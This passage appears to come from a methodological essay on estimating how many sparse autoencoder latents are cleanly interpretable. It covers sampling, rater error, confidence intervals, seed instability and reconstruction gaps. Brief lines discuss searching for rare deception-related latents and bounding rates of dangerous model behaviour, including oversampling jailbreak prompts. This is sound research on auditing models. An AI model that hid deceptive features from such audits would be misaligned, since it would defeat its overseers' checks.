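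SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, uses a different mixture. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), it tests each description on 14 short stretches of text: two of the latent's strongest activations, two drawn with probability proportional to activation, and ten drawn at random. This takes little compute and works for comparing whole SAEs, since the errors average out over many latents. But 14 stretches are too few to classify one latent, because only four are certain to activate it. Even with 50 activating passages, the margin of error on a latent's precision is about 11 percentage points. If many latents are just below the pass mark and few are just above it, this noise will move more latents above the mark than below it, and the estimated share of clean latents will be too high.

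Recall needs a separate sample of text that contains the concept, whether or not the latent fires on it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes that the most common kind of human rating uses only highly activating inputs, so it measures one side of the match. (The paper calls that side recall, but it is precision as defined here.)

Rare concepts make this expensive, since a random sample of inputs may not contain the concept at all. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found a cheaper way for neurons in image models. They wanted the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across a whole dataset. Having three people label every image for one neuron would cost about $600. Instead, they proceeded as follows:

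1. Use an inexpensive image model to guess which images contain the concept.
2. Give images a higher chance of selection if they affect the correlation more, judging by the neuron's activation and the guess. Every image keeps some chance.
3. Have people label the selected images.
4. Weight each label by $p/q$, where $p$ is the image's chance of selection in a uniform draw and $q$ is its actual chance.

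The weight in the last step has the same effect as dividing by $\pi_i$. The image model's mistakes make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, because people supply the labels used in the estimate. Oikarinen and colleagues needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. The method should also work for text, where a small language model could make the guesses.

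### Blind ratings and hidden controls

Rater errors matter most when a concept is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among crowd workers. If 100 of 10,000 images contain the concept, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 of the others.

A majority vote among three raters can be misleading when a concept is rare. If only 1% of images contain the concept, an image with two "yes" votes out of three has about a 6% chance of containing it, and an image with three has about a 75% chance. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the votes with the concept's estimated frequency, which reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. Together with the better sampling, this cut the cost of their main study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

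Raters should not know which model or method a unit comes from. A further precaution would be to hide null controls among the real units, such as latents from an SAE trained on a random network. The batch could also include units that researchers already know to be clean. If $a$ is the share of real units that pass, $f$ is the share of unclean units that pass by mistake and $s$ is the share of clean units that pass, then the true share of clean units is

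$$p = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

If 50% of the real units, 20% of the null controls and 90% of the known clean units pass, the corrected share of clean units is $(0.5 - 0.2)/(0.9 - 0.2) \approx 43\%$.

This correction assumes that raters pass unclean latents in the real model as often as they pass the controls, which may be false. A random network can also contain latents that detect a single word perfectly, and passing those is not a mistake if the test checks only when a latent fires. A paper should report the raw pass rates next to any corrected figure.

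### Failures, sample size and intervals

Some units will be impossible to rate, for instance because they fire on too few passages. Suppose researchers draw 400 latents, can't rate 20 of them, and find that 266 of the other 380 pass, which is 70%. The share for all 400 could be anywhere from 66.5%, if all 20 would fail, to 71.5%, if all 20 would pass. Reporting this range is more informative than dropping the 20 latents and reporting 70%.

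For a simple random sample of $n$ units with an observed share $p$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400}} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

If 70% of 400 sampled latents are clean, the sample therefore supports an estimate of roughly 65–75% for the whole model. Halving the margin takes four times as many latents. The size of the dictionary hardly matters, so 400 latents are about as informative for a dictionary of 34 million as for one of 16,384. But a sample large enough for the whole model can be far too small for comparing layers. Spreading 400 latents over 40 layers leaves only ten per layer, with a margin of about 28 points either way for each.

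The formula fails when no unit has the property, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose researchers check 50 latents and find that none is unclean. If the true share of unclean latents were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$$

If a random sample of $n$ latents contains no unclean ones, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the unclean share at about $3/n$, or 6% for 50 latents. Finding 50 clean latents out of 50 is therefore compatible with about 2 million unclean latents in a dictionary of 34 million.

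Random samples are also a poor way to find rare things. If one latent in 10,000 is related to deception, researchers would need to draw about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A targeted search is much better for that purpose, but its results are not suitable for estimating prevalence.

### Established methods and proposals

Statisticians have used stratification, inverse-probability weights and confidence intervals for decades. Interpretability researchers use several of the other steps, including random draws of latents, blind ratings and text sampled from the whole activation range, although usually not all in one study. Weighting inputs by their chance of selection has a good precedent in work on image neurons.

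Three steps are proposals: hiding null controls among the rated units, reporting shares both by count and by activations, and giving a range for unrated latents. No published census of a language model appears to combine all these steps with tests of precision, recall and causal role. Causal tests are probably the hardest to standardise, because researchers have to decide in advance which change in the output to expect if a description is correct.

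By the end of 2022, 104 papers and preprints had reused the Allen survey's data, many for purposes its designers had not planned. A census could make its data reusable too by releasing every rating along with the passages behind it. Other researchers could then apply a stricter or more lenient definition of a clean match without repeating the work.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

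A model's neurons form a fixed list, but an SAE's latents depend on its random starting weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the starting weights. For each of the 16,384 latents in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

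On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of the latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the SAEs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%. An older SAE design had almost no unstable latents, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

The unstable latents seem to matter less to the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned word fragments more often (39% against 11%).

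Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so they are not just noise. Many different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and an SAE's random start may determine which pair it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features shared a two-dimensional plane. Latents for those 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while latents for the other 80 nearly always did.

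Neuroscientists have a similar problem with electrode recordings, because they rely on software to assign each spike to a neuron. De Vries and colleagues describe a test of six such programs on one session from the Allen survey. More than 1,000 of the apparent neurons were detected by just one program, and only 73 by at least five. In that case, simulations suggested that most of those detected by just one program were false positives.

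The statement "latent 4,021 is clean" is therefore about one training run. The share of clean latents could still be much the same in every run, even if the latents themselves differ. To make a claim about SAEs of a certain kind, researchers need to sample training runs as well as latents. If they draw $n$ latents from each of $m$ SAEs, the variance of the estimated share is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{mn}$$

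where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the true share between runs. Suppose this is three points and the average share is 70%. Rating 400 latents from one SAE gives a margin of about 7.4 points, but rating 100 from each of four SAEs gives 5.4 points for the same number of ratings. Rating every latent in a single SAE would still leave a margin of 5.9 points.

Using stability as another stratum would keep good latents in the census that a stability filter can remove. Of the 17 protein latents that passed Jedryszek and Crook's intruder test, five marked functional sites, such as places where a protein binds zinc. A filter that required an average similarity of 0.5 across two other SAEs would have dropped four of those five. Stability is still a useful check, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share of latents collapsed when they trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, even though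 auto-interpretation scores could stay high.

### Training data and dictionary size

The amount of training data also changes the dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents in the 5-million-token run closely matched a latent in the largest run, and 29% did in the 50-million-token run. The matching rule was stricter than that of Gerasimov and colleagues, so the percentages aren't comparable with theirs. The smaller runs were already close to the largest one on several standard measures, including reconstruction, so two SAEs can perform about equally well and still contain mostly different latents.

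The choice of training activations for an SAE can introduce selection effects before anyone samples its latents. Ghosh and colleagues trained some SAEs on a random subset of activations and others on a subset chosen to be as varied as possible, which favoured unusually large activations. The SAEs trained on the varied subset had higher auto-interpretation scores in 79% of comparisons, but their reconstruction was generally worse. Examining every latent in such an SAE might reveal more interpretable latents partly because the SAE represents ordinary activations less faithfully.

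A share by count can change with dictionary size even when the model stays the same. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents, 300 of them clean. In a larger dictionary, 100 of the clean latents each split into five narrower clean ones, and nothing else changes. Now 700 of 1,400 latents are clean, so the share has risen from 30% to 50%. The share by activations stays the same if the narrower latents together fire exactly as often as the ones they replaced. This is a good reason to weight by activations when comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

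### What the SAE fails to reconstruct

An SAE only approximates a model's activations, and none of its latents capture what it misses. In the designs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared, SAEs explained 83–90% of the variance. Even a well-designed sample of latents leaves out the remaining 10–17%.

One option is to report a range, as for unrated latents. Suppose clean latents account for 70% of what an SAE reconstructs, and the SAE explains 89% of the variance. Clean latents then account for about 62% of the total. The unexplained 11% could be entirely clean or entirely unclean, so the range is 62–73%. The estimate is rough because latents' directions overlap and their contributions don't sum exactly. Variance is also an imperfect guide to importance, as the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues on simple and complex features showed.

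Researchers can measure the importance of the missing part more directly by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model's predictions get. They often report the result as the share of loss recovered, compared with setting the activations to zero. This can make the gap look small because setting a layer to zero raises the loss so much. If the model's normal loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12, an SAE that recovers 99% still leaves a loss of 2.1, and that increase of 0.1 is easier to interpret than the 99%.

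### Sampling prompts instead of units

Another approach is to sample the model's behavior. Researchers would draw prompts at random from a defined source, such as a month of user conversations, try to explain the model's answer to each one, and calculate the share they could explain. Lindsey and colleagues did something like this informally when they reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they chose the prompts themselves.

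Sampling prompts avoids some of the difficulties with dictionaries. The source of prompts doesn't change when someone retrains an SAE, and anything the SAE fails to reconstruct counts against the explanation instead of being left out of the sampling frame. An explanation can also involve attention layers or combinations of units, which a census of single units doesn't cover.

The sampling frame is harder to define, though, because no complete list of possible prompts exists and last month's conversations may not resemble next month's. Judging whether an explanation is adequate also takes more work than judging whether a latent fits its description. Random samples can miss rare behaviour here too. If researchers examine 3,000 random prompts and see no dangerous behaviour, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on its rate, which would be 1,000 cases a day for a service with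 a million daily conversations. Researchers could draw extra prompts from risky categories, such as jailbreaks, and use inverse-probability weights to estimate the overall rate.

Researchers can also sample units by starting from prompts. They pick a random token from ordinary text, then randomly pick one of the latents that fire on it. If the SAE activates the same number of latents on every token, each latent's chance of selection is proportional to how often it fires. In the example with 100,000 latents, this procedure would give 70% without strata or weights. It would seldom select any particular rare latent, so it would estimate the 35% poorly.
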